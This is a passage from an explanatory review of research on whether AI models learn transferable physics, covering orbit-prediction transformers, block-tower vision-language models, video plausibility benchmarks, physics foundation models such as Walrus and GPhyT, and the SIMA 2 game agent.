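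Pretraining still helped with new questions. A transformer trained from scratch to say whether black or white had more pieces was right 75.4% of the time, and a pretrained one 95.6%, a transfer gain of 0.82. Yet on the part of the probe that measures whether a model treats identical boards alike, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and the untrained one 0.71. A large transfer gain is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the underlying rules. Still, across the five types of network in the study, those with better probe scores also tended to do better on the new questions.

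### A small test of language models

Vafa and colleagues could not fine-tune the leading language models, so they put the examples in the prompt. They tested o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google on five solar systems. For each system, the prompt listed a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them. The researchers told the models that the planet orbited a sun, but not that the ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other 440 times were poor.

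The task is easy for anyone who thinks of gravity. The masses in a single system are constant, so every missing number is k/r², and one known force is enough to find k. All three models could presumably have stated Newton's law when prompted, but they apparently had trouble recognizing that it applied to an unlabelled column of numbers. But this was a small test of 2025 models and covered only one quantity.

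### What made force appear

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure. They identified three inductive biases that the original transformer lacked and added them one at a time.

The first is spatial smoothness, which means that the model should represent nearby places similarly. Dividing space into 7,000 bins destroys this, because the network starts with an unrelated random code for each bin and has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the original transformer had only partly learned this. The best linear readout of a bin's position from its code had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A model that represents positions this poorly cannot accurately calculate distances, or the inverse-square force that depends on them.

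More data improve the map, but finer bins make it harder to learn. In a simpler one-dimensional experiment, the researchers found

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Ten times as many bins therefore need about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. The simplest solution is to drop the bins and give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

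That can make predictions unstable. When a model predicts one position after another, each small error feeds into the next prediction, and with ordinary coordinates nothing limits how far the predictions can drift. In the experiments, the simulated planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to correct for errors. At every amount of data tested, models that used ordinary coordinates with the right amount of noise predicted better than models that used bins.

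Force did not appear clearly until they added temporal locality, the assumption that the future depends only on the very recent past. For short time steps, Newtonian motion approximately follows

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it toward the star. In these simulations the time step was 0.2, and a planet at distance 1 had an acceleration of 1, so the bend was 0.04 there and 0.01 at distance 2. A model that receives only two positions has too few points to determine an ellipse, so it needs something like this last term.

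The results fit this account closely. When the model received two past positions, a linear probe (a simple readout fitted to the network's internal activity) recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 past positions, this fell to about 0.9. For the size and shape of the ellipse, R² rose from about 0.9 with two positions to about 0.998 with 100. The same architecture thus learned something like Newton's method from two positions and something like Kepler's from 100.

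The Keplerian version was also better at long-range prediction, because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two points. Training for accuracy alone therefore put no pressure on the long-context model to compute forces instead.

### How much help is too much?

If a model represents force only after researchers restrict it in the right way, the researchers have done part of the abstraction themselves. The more specific their help was, the more this weakens the case for a transfer milestone. Temporal locality is a mild assumption that isn't specific to gravity. It also holds for springs, pendulums and most of classical mechanics, so a developer could build it in once and use it in many domains.

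This assumption doesn't hold in every domain, though. The next word of a novel may depend on something 200 pages earlier, and a model that received only the last two words would write badly. A general system would have to work out for itself how much of the past matters in each domain. In this experiment, the researchers chose how much of the past to provide because they already knew what kind of equation they wanted.

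The simulations also made gravity easier to learn than the original ones did, because every star had the same mass. When star masses vary, a planet near a heavy star and one near a light star can have the same two positions, so the model needs at least a third to determine how strongly the path bends. The two-position method would therefore not work on the data from Vafa and colleagues, although three or four positions might be enough. Liu and colleagues also tested for force with linear probes, which show that the information is present in the network but not that the model would use it to answer a new question.

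Ho expects that large models with enough data can learn physical laws without having them built in. The orbit experiments are evidence against this when the data are narrow, since a model trained on 20 billion tokens of orbits did not learn Newton's law. They are much weaker evidence about her proposal, which is to train on many kinds of physical systems. One law might then be easier to learn than a separate ellipse-like shortcut for every system.

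### Learning by building towers

Another possibility is that models need to act on the world as well as watch it, as children do when they play with blocks. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that takes images and text. Each image showed a small tower of coloured cubes with one cube out of place, either on top of the tower or on the floor beside it.

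The researchers trained separate copies of the model on four tasks. In one, the model judged whether a tower was stable. In the other three, it gave numbers to centre the top block, to move the side block across to the tower's position, or to move the side block across and up onto the tower. Half of the copies learned by reinforcement learning, trying 16 answers per image and receiving a reward based on the resulting tower. The other half learned from examples of correct answers. Each copy trained for 10,000 steps and then took all four tests.

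The table gives the scores after reinforcement learning and, in brackets, the scores after training on correct answers. A perfect score is 1 in the top row and 20 in the others. Unreadable answers lose points, so scores can be negative.

| Tested on | Trained to judge stability | Trained to centre top block | Trained to move side block across | Trained to move side block across and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
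| Judging stability | 0.94 (0.97) | 0.79 (0.62) | 0.50 (0.60) | −0.26 (0.51) |
| Centring top block | 10.6 (12.2) | 20.0 (20.0) | 0.0 (−0.1) | 0.8 (−0.2) |
| Moving side block across | −0.4 (−0.4) | −0.2 (−0.3) | 20.0 (20.0) | 5.4 (19.3) |
| Moving side block across and up | −0.7 (−0.8) | −0.5 (−0.6) | 3.7 (−5.0) | 17.3 (19.9) |

Nearly every model mastered its own task, but none transferred reliably to all the others, and interaction gave no clear advantage. The most telling failure is in transfer between centring the top block and moving the side block across. Both tasks require one number that brings a block to the middle, and they differ mainly in that the side block starts farther away. This difference is close to the smallest of the five gaps, which is new cases under one law, yet scores fell from 20 to about zero in both directions.

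Some of the low scores reflect the format of the answers. The model trained by reinforcement learning to move a block across and up scored only 5.4 when it only had to move the block across, largely because it kept giving two numbers instead of one. Counting only its valid answers raises the score to 12.8. The 0.79 figure is uncertain because the paper's text gives 0.62 for the same result.

On 100 photographs of real wooden towers, the copies trained to judge stability were right about 60% of the time, below the human average. Yet before this training, linear probes could already read both the stability of a simulated tower and the position of its top block from the original model. The researchers suspect that a few pixels reveal the answer, but even if they do, the model had information that it did not use.

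There was more transfer in learning speed. The researchers took an older 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to centre blocks and trained it briefly to judge stability. It passed the chance level within five steps, while the original model took 25. Part of this advantage came from having already learned the answer format. But the original model was still less accurate after 100 steps, when it too answered in the right format. Faster learning counts as transfer under the definition used here, so the study found some, though far too little for a milestone.

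Even the largest model had only 32 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and training changed only small added components. Each copy was also trained on a very narrow set of images. Training a model on one task for 10,000 steps does little to keep its skill general, and training the older model for longer, up to 48,000 steps, made it fit that one task even more closely.

### Judging whether a video is possible

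*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested broader models on much simpler physical knowledge. The benchmark covers four principles that infants begin to grasp early: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and do not pass through one another. Its 1,416 videos come in sets of four, two possible and two impossible. In one set, a ball rolling down a path should go straight on if the path is clear, but cannot if a brick is in the way. A model therefore cannot succeed by learning that a particular movement always looks wrong.

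Language models that accept video gave a yes or no answer. For models that predict video, the researchers measured surprise, the difference between the predicted and the actual continuation. It should be larger for impossible events. On the 344 videos whose answers are secret, people scored 92.4%, and guessing gives 50%. The best model, Meta's video predictor V-JEPA 2, scored 56.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.1%.

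An earlier version of V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys benchmark but only 54.7% on the more realistic videos of IntPhys 2. The original score was probably too high, so the drop overstates the failure to transfer. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026), Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues rebuilt the original benchmark to remove a rendering flaw that models could exploit. The best models they tested on it, including versions of V-JEPA 2, scored about 71%. IntPhys 2 also hides objects for longer and often moves the camera, so it tests memory as well as physics.

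Scores from 2026 are still low. On the main public set of 1,012 videos, Bordes and colleagues had earlier measured 57.5% for V-JEPA 2 from its own prediction errors, against 96.4% for people. Researchers have since used labelled videos to train probes, which can find information that prediction errors miss. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports about 58% for a large version of V-JEPA 2, and *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports roughly 55–68% for a range of video models. Even a much higher score would need careful interpretation, because a benchmark result alone does not fully separate sensitivity to physics from a general ability to follow change over time, as *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) notes.

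Language models have a different weakness. They tend to report what usually happens rather than what did happen. In *From Priors to Perception*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o a ball that rolled past a row of dominoes without touching them, and the model answered as if the ball had knocked them over. The researchers then trained smaller models on 660 pairs of similar videos, one showing an expected event and the other an unexpected one. One model went from judging both videos in a pair correctly 14% of the time to 42%, and the improvement carried over to IntPhys 2. Training on contrasts between similar scenes may therefore transfer better than long practice on one task.

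### What this implies for frontier models

The orbit transformer shows that a model can predict motion almost perfectly without having learned the law, so good predictions alone do not establish that a model of any size has learned it. The experiment cannot show that larger models fail in the same way. A frontier model has been trained on physics textbooks and can write a program that applies Newton's law, whereas the orbit transformer was trained only on coordinates and could not write one.

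Direct tests of stronger models are therefore more informative, and they still show large gaps. One test in *PhysMind* (2026) uses pairs of videos in which objects start the final phase in the same places but differ in a hidden mechanical property. The model has to infer that property from earlier motion, much as an astronomer infers a star's mass from an orbit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got both videos right in about 22% of pairs, compared with about 23% for random guessing.

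Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested Google's Gemini-4 Argon on matching silent videos to sounds, for example by counting drum strikes. It averaged 65%, compared with 60% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 95% for people. Argon matched materials to their sounds 79% of the time in recordings of real objects, but only 58.5% of the time in computer-made clips that differed only in the material. The researchers suspect that the model recalls how familiar objects sound instead of inferring the material from the evidence.

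Poor perception may explain some of these failures. Many models receive only a few video frames per second, and people also get much worse at judging whether sound and picture are synchronized when they see two frames per second instead of 30. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, thought that ordinary engineering could significantly improve performance on IntPhys 2. The five-point rise from one Gemini model to the next is consistent with this, but most of the gap between models and people remains.

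Frontier models can also use a tool to supply the physics. In *PhysMent* (2026), language models solved physics problems with a simulator, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 29.5% to 66.7% when it could use more rounds of interaction. The simulator already contained the laws, so the model only had to decide what to try and how to interpret the result. That may be enough for many practical purposes, but it would not help where nobody has yet written down the law the simulator needs.

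## Can one model carry physics from one physical system to another?

Simulating a physical system can be very slow, even when its laws are known. A high-quality simulation of turbulent gas can take months on a supercomputer. Researchers therefore train neural networks to imitate simulators, usually with a separate network for each physical system. A physics foundation model is a single network trained on many simulated systems. Researchers hope that what it learns about one system will help with the others.

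### How the models learn

The training data are snapshots. Each one records the state of a simulated system at one moment as numbers on a grid, such as the pressure, temperature and velocity at every point. A simulator gets from one snapshot to the next by applying an equation. For heat in a metal rod, a simple version is

new temperature = old temperature + k × (left neighbour + right neighbour − 2 × old temperature)

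where k depends on the metal and the time step. If k is 0.1 and a rod at 20 degrees has a single point at 80, that point cools to 68 degrees in one step and its two neighbours warm to 26. The network never receives this rule. It receives one or more snapshots and predicts the next, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The same rule, with a different k, also describes ink that spreads along a narrow tube of still water.

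Predicting one step ahead is rarely enough to be useful. In a rollout, each prediction becomes part of the model's next input, so the model can continue for as long as the user likes, but its errors build up. For example, a 1% error that grows by a fifth at every step reaches about 80% after 24 steps.

Much of the training data comes from *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024), a public collection that Ho's research collaboration, Polymathic AI, built with specialists in each field. It holds 15 terabytes of simulations in 16 datasets, whose subjects include sound in a maze, chemical reactions, convection, supernovae and the aftermath of neutron star mergers. Some datasets contain thousands of simulations, but the one on neutron star mergers has only eight.

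Ohana and colleagues also trained four common types of network for 12 hours each on a single graphics processor. On their error scale, 0 is perfect and a model that predicts the average value everywhere scores 1. The best one-step errors ranged from 0.0005 for sound waves scattering off a corrugated surface to 0.70 for a polymer solution, and no type of network was best on every dataset. Because the errors differ by a factor of more than 1,000 between systems, an average over all of them is a poor guide to performance on any one system.

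### What GPhyT's zero-shot result covers

Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, trained the General Physics Transformer (GPhyT) on seven datasets with 2.4 million snapshots, or 1.8 terabytes. Three datasets came from The Well. The researchers made the other four themselves, to add solid obstacles, heated surfaces and water that pushes air out of a porous material. The largest version of the model has 385 million parameters. Its network estimates how fast each quantity is changing at each point, and a standard numerical formula does the rest:

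next state = current state + rate of change × time step

GPhyT's input doesn't identify the physical system or its equations, so the model has to infer them from four consecutive snapshots, a form of in-context learning. To encourage this, the researchers varied the time between snapshots and rescaled each dataset separately, so the model could not rely on fixed units. Predictions were worst with a single snapshot, which cannot show how fast the system is changing, and improved most when a second was added.

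On familiar systems, GPhyT had the lowest median one-step error. The next-best model, DPOT, had a squared error seven times as large. GPhyT's lead shrank in longer rollouts, and another model, Poseidon, was slightly better towards the end of 24 steps. All the models had the same training data, so these comparisons show that GPhyT has a good design, but not whether learning about one system helped it with another.

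The zero-shot tests are more relevant to transfer. Some used familiar systems with new boundary conditions. In the training simulations of shock waves, for example, gas that left one side of the region came back on the opposite side, while in the test it could leave without returning. The other tests used two systems absent from training, a supersonic flow past an obstacle and a turbulent layer where hot and cold gas mix and lose heat. Across all the zero-shot tests, GPhyT was the only foundation model whose median error stayed below 1 for the full 24 steps, where 1 is again the error from predicting the average everywhere. On the two new systems, its predictions looked plausible but were much less accurate than on familiar ones.

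GPhyT handled new combinations of mostly familiar physics, so Wiesner and colleagues go too far in describing the two systems as completely new physics. The supersonic flow obeys the same equations for a frictionless gas as the shock waves in the training data, and GPhyT had also trained on flows around obstacles. The layer of mixing gas adds one term, for cooling, to those equations. GPhyT's ability to handle these combinations is still useful because most models in the field need retraining for each new case. It works only in two dimensions and covers only fluids and heat. The researchers also emphasize that none of the models they tested could replace a numerical solver.

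### Starting from ordinary video

*PhysiX* (Nguyen, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) attempts a more distant transfer, from natural video to physics simulations. The team started with Cosmos, an NVIDIA model that had learned to predict natural video. They converted simulations into tokens and continued training this 4.5-billion-parameter model on eight of The Well's datasets together. The conversion to tokens loses fine detail, so a second, smaller network sharpened the model's predictions.

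According to Nguyen and colleagues, PhysiX had the lowest one-step error on five of the eight datasets. Its largest advantage was on shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. Its error was 0.070, compared with 0.808 for the best specialized network. But Ohana and colleagues list an error of 0.103 for their best network on the same dataset, which would reduce the advantage from more than elevenfold to about 1.5-fold. If Ohana and colleagues' figures are used for all the specialized networks, PhysiX leads on four datasets. The two sets of figures may not be exactly comparable, but the size of the improvement is clearly uncertain.

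PhysiX also predicted sound in a maze poorly. Its one-step error was six times that of the best specialized network, and in longer rollouts it did worse than simply predicting the average.

Comparing PhysiX with small specialized networks cannot show how much training on video helped, because PhysiX is also much larger and trained on several systems at once. The part of the model that turns snapshots into tokens provides more direct evidence. It learned faster and reconstructed the snapshots better when it started from the video model than when it started from scratch. So some of what it learned from natural video transferred, though this could be a general skill at compressing moving images that involves little physics.

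### From simulation to a laboratory tank

Walrus, Polymathic AI's foundation model, has 1.3 billion parameters and handles both two- and three-dimensional systems. Polymathic AI trained it mainly on The Well. The most impressive result with Walrus so far is in *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence* (Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on the Rayleigh–Taylor instability. This instability occurs when a heavy fluid lies on top of a lighter one. Any ripple in the boundary grows as the heavy fluid sinks in spikes and the light fluid rises in bubbles, until the two meet in a turbulent layer that keeps thickening. The instability also occurs in exploding stars and in the fuel capsules of some fusion experiments.

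Once the turbulence has developed, the layer grows approximately as

h ~ αAgt²

where h is the thickness of the mixed layer, g is the strength of gravity and t is time. A is the Atwood number, a measure of the contrast in density:

A = (ρ₁ − ρ₂) / (ρ₁ + ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ is the density of the upper fluid and ρ₂ that of the lower one. A is 0 when the densities are equal and close to 1 when the upper fluid is far denser. The layer grows as t², as does the distance a dropped stone falls, and the coefficient α measures how fast the layer grows for a given gravity and density contrast.

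Suppose the upper liquid is 2% denser than the lower one, so A is about 0.01. After 5 seconds, the mixed layer extends about 5 cm to each side of the original boundary if α is 0.02, and about 17 cm if α is 0.07.

Idealized simulations typically give an α of 0.02–0.03, while most laboratory experiments give 0.06–0.07, and researchers have debated the reason for decades. The leading explanation is that the two start from different conditions. In many experiments, pulling out a barrier between the liquids leaves large waves behind. An idealized simulation starts with only short ripples, which have to merge before large structures can form, and this slows the growth. Another explanation is that salt spreads through real water hundreds of times more slowly than the simulations assume. Some simulation codes also blur the boundary between the fluids, which weakens the force that drives the mixing.

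Mukhopadhyay and colleagues pretrained a version of Walrus on 18 datasets that did not include this instability. The model failed when they tested it zero-shot on the instability, whether the opening frames came from a simulation or from the laboratory. It had to learn from examples of the instability, but it needed very few.

After fine-tuning on three simulations in three dimensions, the model reproduced the layer's growth in an unseen fourth, with an α of about 0.02. This is a demanding test because the researchers calculated α from the square of the layer's growth rate, so a growth rate 10% too high makes α 21% too high. The model also reproduced how the energy was divided among swirls of different sizes. Training on three simulations instead of one reduced its error from about 11% to 4% for medium-sized swirls and from about 29% to 8% for the smallest.

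Three other types of network failed on the same task, although they processed as many training samples as Walrus during the comparison. But they differ from Walrus in design as well as in pretraining, so the comparison does not show how much Walrus gained from transfer. Measuring that gain would require training a network with Walrus's design from scratch on the same three simulations.

For the laboratory test, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Walrus on ten flat slices from a single simulation. The real data came from a tank of two liquids, where a thin sheet of laser light showed one slice of the flow after the barrier was removed. Walrus received the first two frames and predicted the rest. Its α rose into the laboratory range, near 0.07. When the same weights were used with opening frames from a simulation, α settled near 0.02. In other copies, which received one or three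 frames, α also moved towards the laboratory value.

Walrus had trained on no laboratory data, so this step was zero-shot. The opening frames gave it some help, because they show the large waves that are thought to cause the faster growth. But they do not show the later growth, and every simulation in the fine-tuning data started with short ripples and grew slowly, so the model had to respond to large waves in a way that its examples of the instability had not shown. It seems to have transferred something more general about how fluids move.

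α may also have risen for the wrong reason. Laboratory frames contain noise and other flaws that were absent from the model's training data, and these might disturb its predictions in a way that happens to increase mixing. The researchers point out that fine-tuning was essential because the pretrained model gave unstable results on the same frames, but the fine-tuned model could still have reacted to the noise. One could check by filtering the large waves out of the laboratory frames but leaving the noise in. If the waves are responsible, α should fall back towards 0.02.

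The match is also limited to one number, late in the experiment. Walrus did not predict the early stage well because it had never trained on the removal of a barrier. Fine-tuning on two laboratory samples mostly corrected this. The dataset had only six samples, three of them for testing, and all were flat slices of a three-dimensional flow.

In another zero-shot test, the three-dimensional model received the opening frames of a flow with stable stratification, in which the surrounding fluid becomes denser with depth. A rising blob reaches fluid lighter than itself and sinks back, so the mixing slows and eventually stops. None of the simulations used for fine-tuning behaved like this. Walrus still predicted that the mixed layer's growth would slow and that the layer would stay near the middle, although at late times it confined the layer less than the reference simulation did. The pretraining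 data included convection, in which warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks, so the model had already seen buoyancy. This makes the result easier to explain, but the result is also what one would expect if transfer had worked.

### The same internal feature in different systems

These tests show what Walrus predicts but not how it makes those predictions. If it has a general concept of rotation, for example, it should use the same internal feature for different systems. *Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) looked for such features in four steps.

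1. They ran Walrus on shear flows with vortices and on smooth shear flows without them, and recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally.
2. They subtracted the average for the smooth flows from the average for the flows with vortices. The result is a "direction" in the space of activations that should represent vortices.
3. They added this direction to the activations while Walrus was predicting another flow, or subtracted it.
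4. They checked how the predicted flow changed.

Adding the direction to the model's activations for a smooth shear flow created vortices in the predicted flow, and subtracting it from the activations for a flow with vortices removed them. This is stronger evidence than a linear probe gives, because changing the activations changed the prediction.

The researchers then used the same direction in other systems. In a fluid heated from below, adding it made convection start earlier and grow larger. In a gas with shock waves, it produced more and larger swirls, mainly along the shock fronts, where real vortices would likely form. Most surprisingly, it turned small moving spots into spirals in a simulation of two reacting chemicals, which has no moving fluid and therefore no vortices. A second direction, found by comparing shear flows sampled at different frame rates, made shock waves move faster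 or slower.

Walrus therefore seems to use some of the same features for different systems, as the abstraction premise requires. But its standard pretraining data include all four systems, so the experiment does not show whether the shared feature would help with a new one.

It is also unclear how much physics the feature contains. Fear and colleagues ask whether Walrus simulates a real disturbance or only changes the output to look more like a vortex. They changed the activations in the last block before the network converts them back into physical quantities, so the direction might represent the appearance of a swirl more than its cause. When they used only the direction's spatial average, several quantities did change together in a plausible way. But with the full spatial pattern, both adding and subtracting it increased convection, which a simple "more rotation" feature should not do.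 Strong steering also made the pressure and velocity physically unrealistic.

### A broader and less favourable test

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, tested transfer much more systematically with a benchmark called PhysBiasBench. It covers five model designs: DPOT, GPhyT, MORPH, MPP and Poseidon. Walrus is not among them. Each design came in four versions, one trained from scratch and three pretrained ones of different sizes. The tests used eight kinds of dynamics, including waves, chemical patterns and turbulence, all in two dimensions. With three mixtures of training data, 25 test conditions and five ways of measuring error over time, this gives

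5 × 4 × 8 × 3 × 25 × 5 = 60,000 measurements

The 25 conditions form a grid. One axis varies how complicated the starting state is, for example from one to five bumps in a simulation of waves. The other varies how much the system changes between frames, which the researchers controlled by keeping every frame of a simulation, or only every second, third, fourth or fifth. The models trained on three conditions, with two to four bumps and every second to fourth frame.

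The table shows the average errors for the balanced training mixture. An error of 0 is perfect, and a model that predicted zero everywhere would score 1. The last column compares each model's error with its error on the conditions it trained on.

| Test condition | Average error | Average error relative to training conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.225 | 1.00 |
| New combination of familiar settings | 0.282 | 2.57 |
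| Starting state outside the training range | 0.287 | 2.55 |
| Frame interval outside the training range | 0.428 | 4.75 |
| Both outside the training range | 0.419 | 4.75 |

In the hardest conditions, the relative error averaged about seven to eight times the reference level. The figures in the last column are averages of ratios, which can overstate how much the typical prediction worsened because a tiny original error can make a ratio very large. For new frame intervals, the median ratio was 1.9.

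Even so, the failure with frame intervals is striking, because the physical law does not change. In the wave simulations, a wave travels about 0.6 grid cells between frames when the test uses every frame, compared with 1.3 to 2.6 cells at the training intervals. The error on waves was about nine times the reference level at both the shorter and the longer test interval, even though the shorter one should make each step easier because less happens between frames. The models had apparently tied the motion of waves to the step sizes in their training data, although five input frames were enough to show how fast the waves were moving.

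This failure occurred on new cases governed by the same law. It resembles the result of the orbit experiments, in which a model predicted planets' orbits very accurately without learning the law of gravity.

Chu and colleagues also measured the transfer gain from pretraining by comparing pretrained models with models of the same design and size trained from scratch. The gain was negative in 15 of the 40 combinations of model design and dynamics. The average gain was −2.3%. Pretraining reduced Poseidon's error on decaying turbulence by 38% but nearly tripled its error on the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a population spreading into new territory.

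That one case has a large effect on the average gain, which would be about +2.7% over the other 39 combinations. Fisher–KPP was also the easiest system for most models, so even a tripled error can be small in absolute terms. On average, pretraining made little difference in this benchmark, but it helped a lot in some cases and did harm in others.

Making the model larger helped, but not reliably. The largest pretrained version was the best of the three in 23 of the 40 combinations. In a quarter of the comparisons, a medium or large version did worse than the small one.

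More complex training data also had a mixed effect. The most complex mixture produced a lower average error than the simplest under every kind of shift, but it reduced the error on familiar conditions by a larger proportion. Relative error, the error on new conditions divided by the error on familiar ones, can therefore rise even when a model improves on both. For example, if a model's error falls from 0.10 to 0.05 on familiar conditions and from 0.40 to 0.30 on new ones, the ratio rises from 4 to 6.

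### How both sets of results can be true

The Walrus and PhysBiasBench results are compatible, partly because they concern different models. Walrus may be better than the five models in the benchmark. It is larger than any version of GPhyT, and its pretraining covers both two and three dimensions. But neither the benchmark nor the laboratory result shows whether Walrus would fail in the same ways as those five models.

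In its developers' own study, GPhyT did better than the other foundation models on new systems. In the benchmark, pretraining reduced its error on decaying turbulence by 20% but increased its error on Fisher–KPP by 64%. Of the two, only the benchmark measures transfer, because it compares GPhyT with an identical network trained from scratch. A model can do worse than that network and still do better than its competitors, so the findings are compatible.

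The amount of target data, which affects any transfer gain, also differs. The benchmark provides 600 training simulations for each kind of dynamics, so a network can learn a great deal from scratch, while the Rayleigh–Taylor study used one to three. A single three-dimensional simulation in that study contains nearly as many grid values as the benchmark's 600 small two-dimensional ones together, but those values all come from one starting state, which gives a network fewer independent examples.

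The two studies also tested different kinds of change. The laboratory frames differed from the simulations mainly in their starting state. In PhysBiasBench, new starting states usually caused milder errors, with a median 1.3 times the reference level, while new frame intervals caused the severe failures. Success with the laboratory frames is therefore consistent with the benchmark's results, even though real frames are much messier than anything in the benchmark.

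A correct value of α is easier to achieve than a correct prediction at every point. In a turbulent flow, tiny differences soon change where each swirl goes, so no model can predict every swirl for long. A model can misplace all of them and still correctly predict how fast the layer grows. PhysBiasBench would count the misplaced swirls as errors because it compares predicted and true values point by point. For many scientific purposes, the speed of growth is the more useful measure. To show that a model has learned a reusable law, researchers would want it to get both the growth speed and the point-by-point values right wherever the flow is predictable.

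The studies support a limited form of the polymathic hypothesis. Training on many physical systems can make a related one much easier to learn, and results from Walrus show that this benefit can sometimes extend to real experiments. The benefit depends on the model, the target system and the kind of change, and even among simple two-dimensional systems, prior training can make learning harder. In the 100-domain cost model, a few domains that did not benefit from transfer accounted for most of the total cost. If physics already contains many such exceptions, a high average saving across all of science will be hard to reach. Running Walrus and an identical network trained from scratch through PhysBiasBench would directly test whether Walrus has fewer of these exceptions.

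## Does physical skill carry over to new worlds and new bodies?

Walrus and the other fluid models only make predictions, so their errors don't affect the fluid itself. A robot has to choose its movements, and each movement changes what its cameras show next. An arm that reaches for a cup and stops a centimetre short may knock it over. The robot then has to deal with a cup on its side, which may never have occurred in its training data.

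Small errors therefore do more damage when a model controls a robot than when it only makes predictions. Suppose a model makes a mistake at one step in 1,000, and a robot never recovers from a mistake. Over 500 steps, or ten seconds for a robot that moves 50 times a second, a model that only predicts the steps of a recording makes an average of 0.5 mistakes. A robot that uses the same model to act has a 39% chance of making a mistake, and because every later step goes wrong too, it spends an average of 107 steps off course. Doubling the length of the task doubles the predictor's mistakes but more than triples the number of steps the robot spends off course. Real robots can often recover, especially if their training data include mistakes and corrections.

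Most of the systems in these experiments are vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "pick up the peeler", and it produces a short series of movements. Developers start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it on recordings of robots, usually ones that a person is operating by remote control. The web data can teach the model what a peeler is, but only the recordings show how a particular arm should hold one.

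### Games that SIMA 2 had never played

SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is a VLA model for video games. It receives the screen image and an instruction, without access to the game's internal data, and responds with key presses and mouse movements. The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model, and trained it mainly on recordings of people playing in three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in the same ten environments.

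In those environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. The researchers then tested both agents in two games left out of training, ASKA and Minecraft. ASKA is a Viking survival game in which the player builds a village. In Minecraft, a building game, they used 50 tasks from the MineDojo set.

SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each game. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could generally complete only the simplest tasks, such as opening the map. In Minecraft, it completed only two of the 50 tasks, digging up dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26 of them at least some of the time.

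These tasks are also hard for people at first. On a subset of them, experienced gamers who had never played either game succeeded on about 32% of first attempts in ASKA and 19% in MineDojo. The SIMA Team thinks SIMA 2 is approaching this level but warns against a direct comparison, because people often ran out of time while the agent tended to explore badly.

The comparison also leaves out how fast people learn. The researchers used first attempts because a person needs only two or three tasks to pick up a game's rules and layout. SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game, but it does so through further training. In ASKA, it practised a fixed set of tasks while a Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. Over several rounds, its score rose above 50, the mark for success, on every task. The training needed no new human demonstrations, but the result depends on Gemini's scores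 being accurate.

### Gemini or game play?

When DeepMind announced SIMA 2, it gave the example of an agent that learns about "mining" in one game and applies the idea to "harvesting" in another. Gemini has presumably trained on thousands of game guides, so it might connect the two words without practice. But the agent must also find the rock or the berry bush, walk up to it and hold down the right button for long enough, which is hard to learn from a game guide.

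Evidence suggests that neither training on game play nor a large language model is enough alone. Without training on game play, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after the researchers worked hard on the prompts. This test did not include the new games. SIMA 1 had plenty of game play but no large language model, and it did badly in new games. However, SIMA 2 differs from SIMA 1 in its data and training methods as well as in using Gemini, so the gap between them doesn't measure Gemini's contribution.

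A cleaner experiment would train copies of the same Gemini model for the same number of hours, some on one game and others on three or ten, and then test them all in ASKA. If the copies trained on one game did as well as those trained on ten, the training would mostly be teaching Gemini to use a keyboard and mouse. If success rose with the number of games, skills from one game would be carrying over to another. A second experiment could keep the games fixed and vary the language model.

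Minecraft is a poor test of new knowledge because the web is full of Minecraft guides and videos. ASKA is a better test, since it has been available to players only since June 2024, but it still shares a lot with the training games, such as gathering wood, crafting tools and fighting. The SIMA Team also tried two less familiar settings, without measuring success rates. In The Gunk, where the player cleans up a planet with a suction device, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving instructions. It also found its way to landmarks in realistic scenes generated by Genie 3, another DeepMind model.

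Training on games made SIMA 2 worse at some other tasks. It scored about 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a programming test, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, and they are small next to the near-total loss of language ability that other researchers have seen after training on actions alone. Still, the training did not simply add skill at games to Gemini's existing abilities.

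### Learning from videos of people

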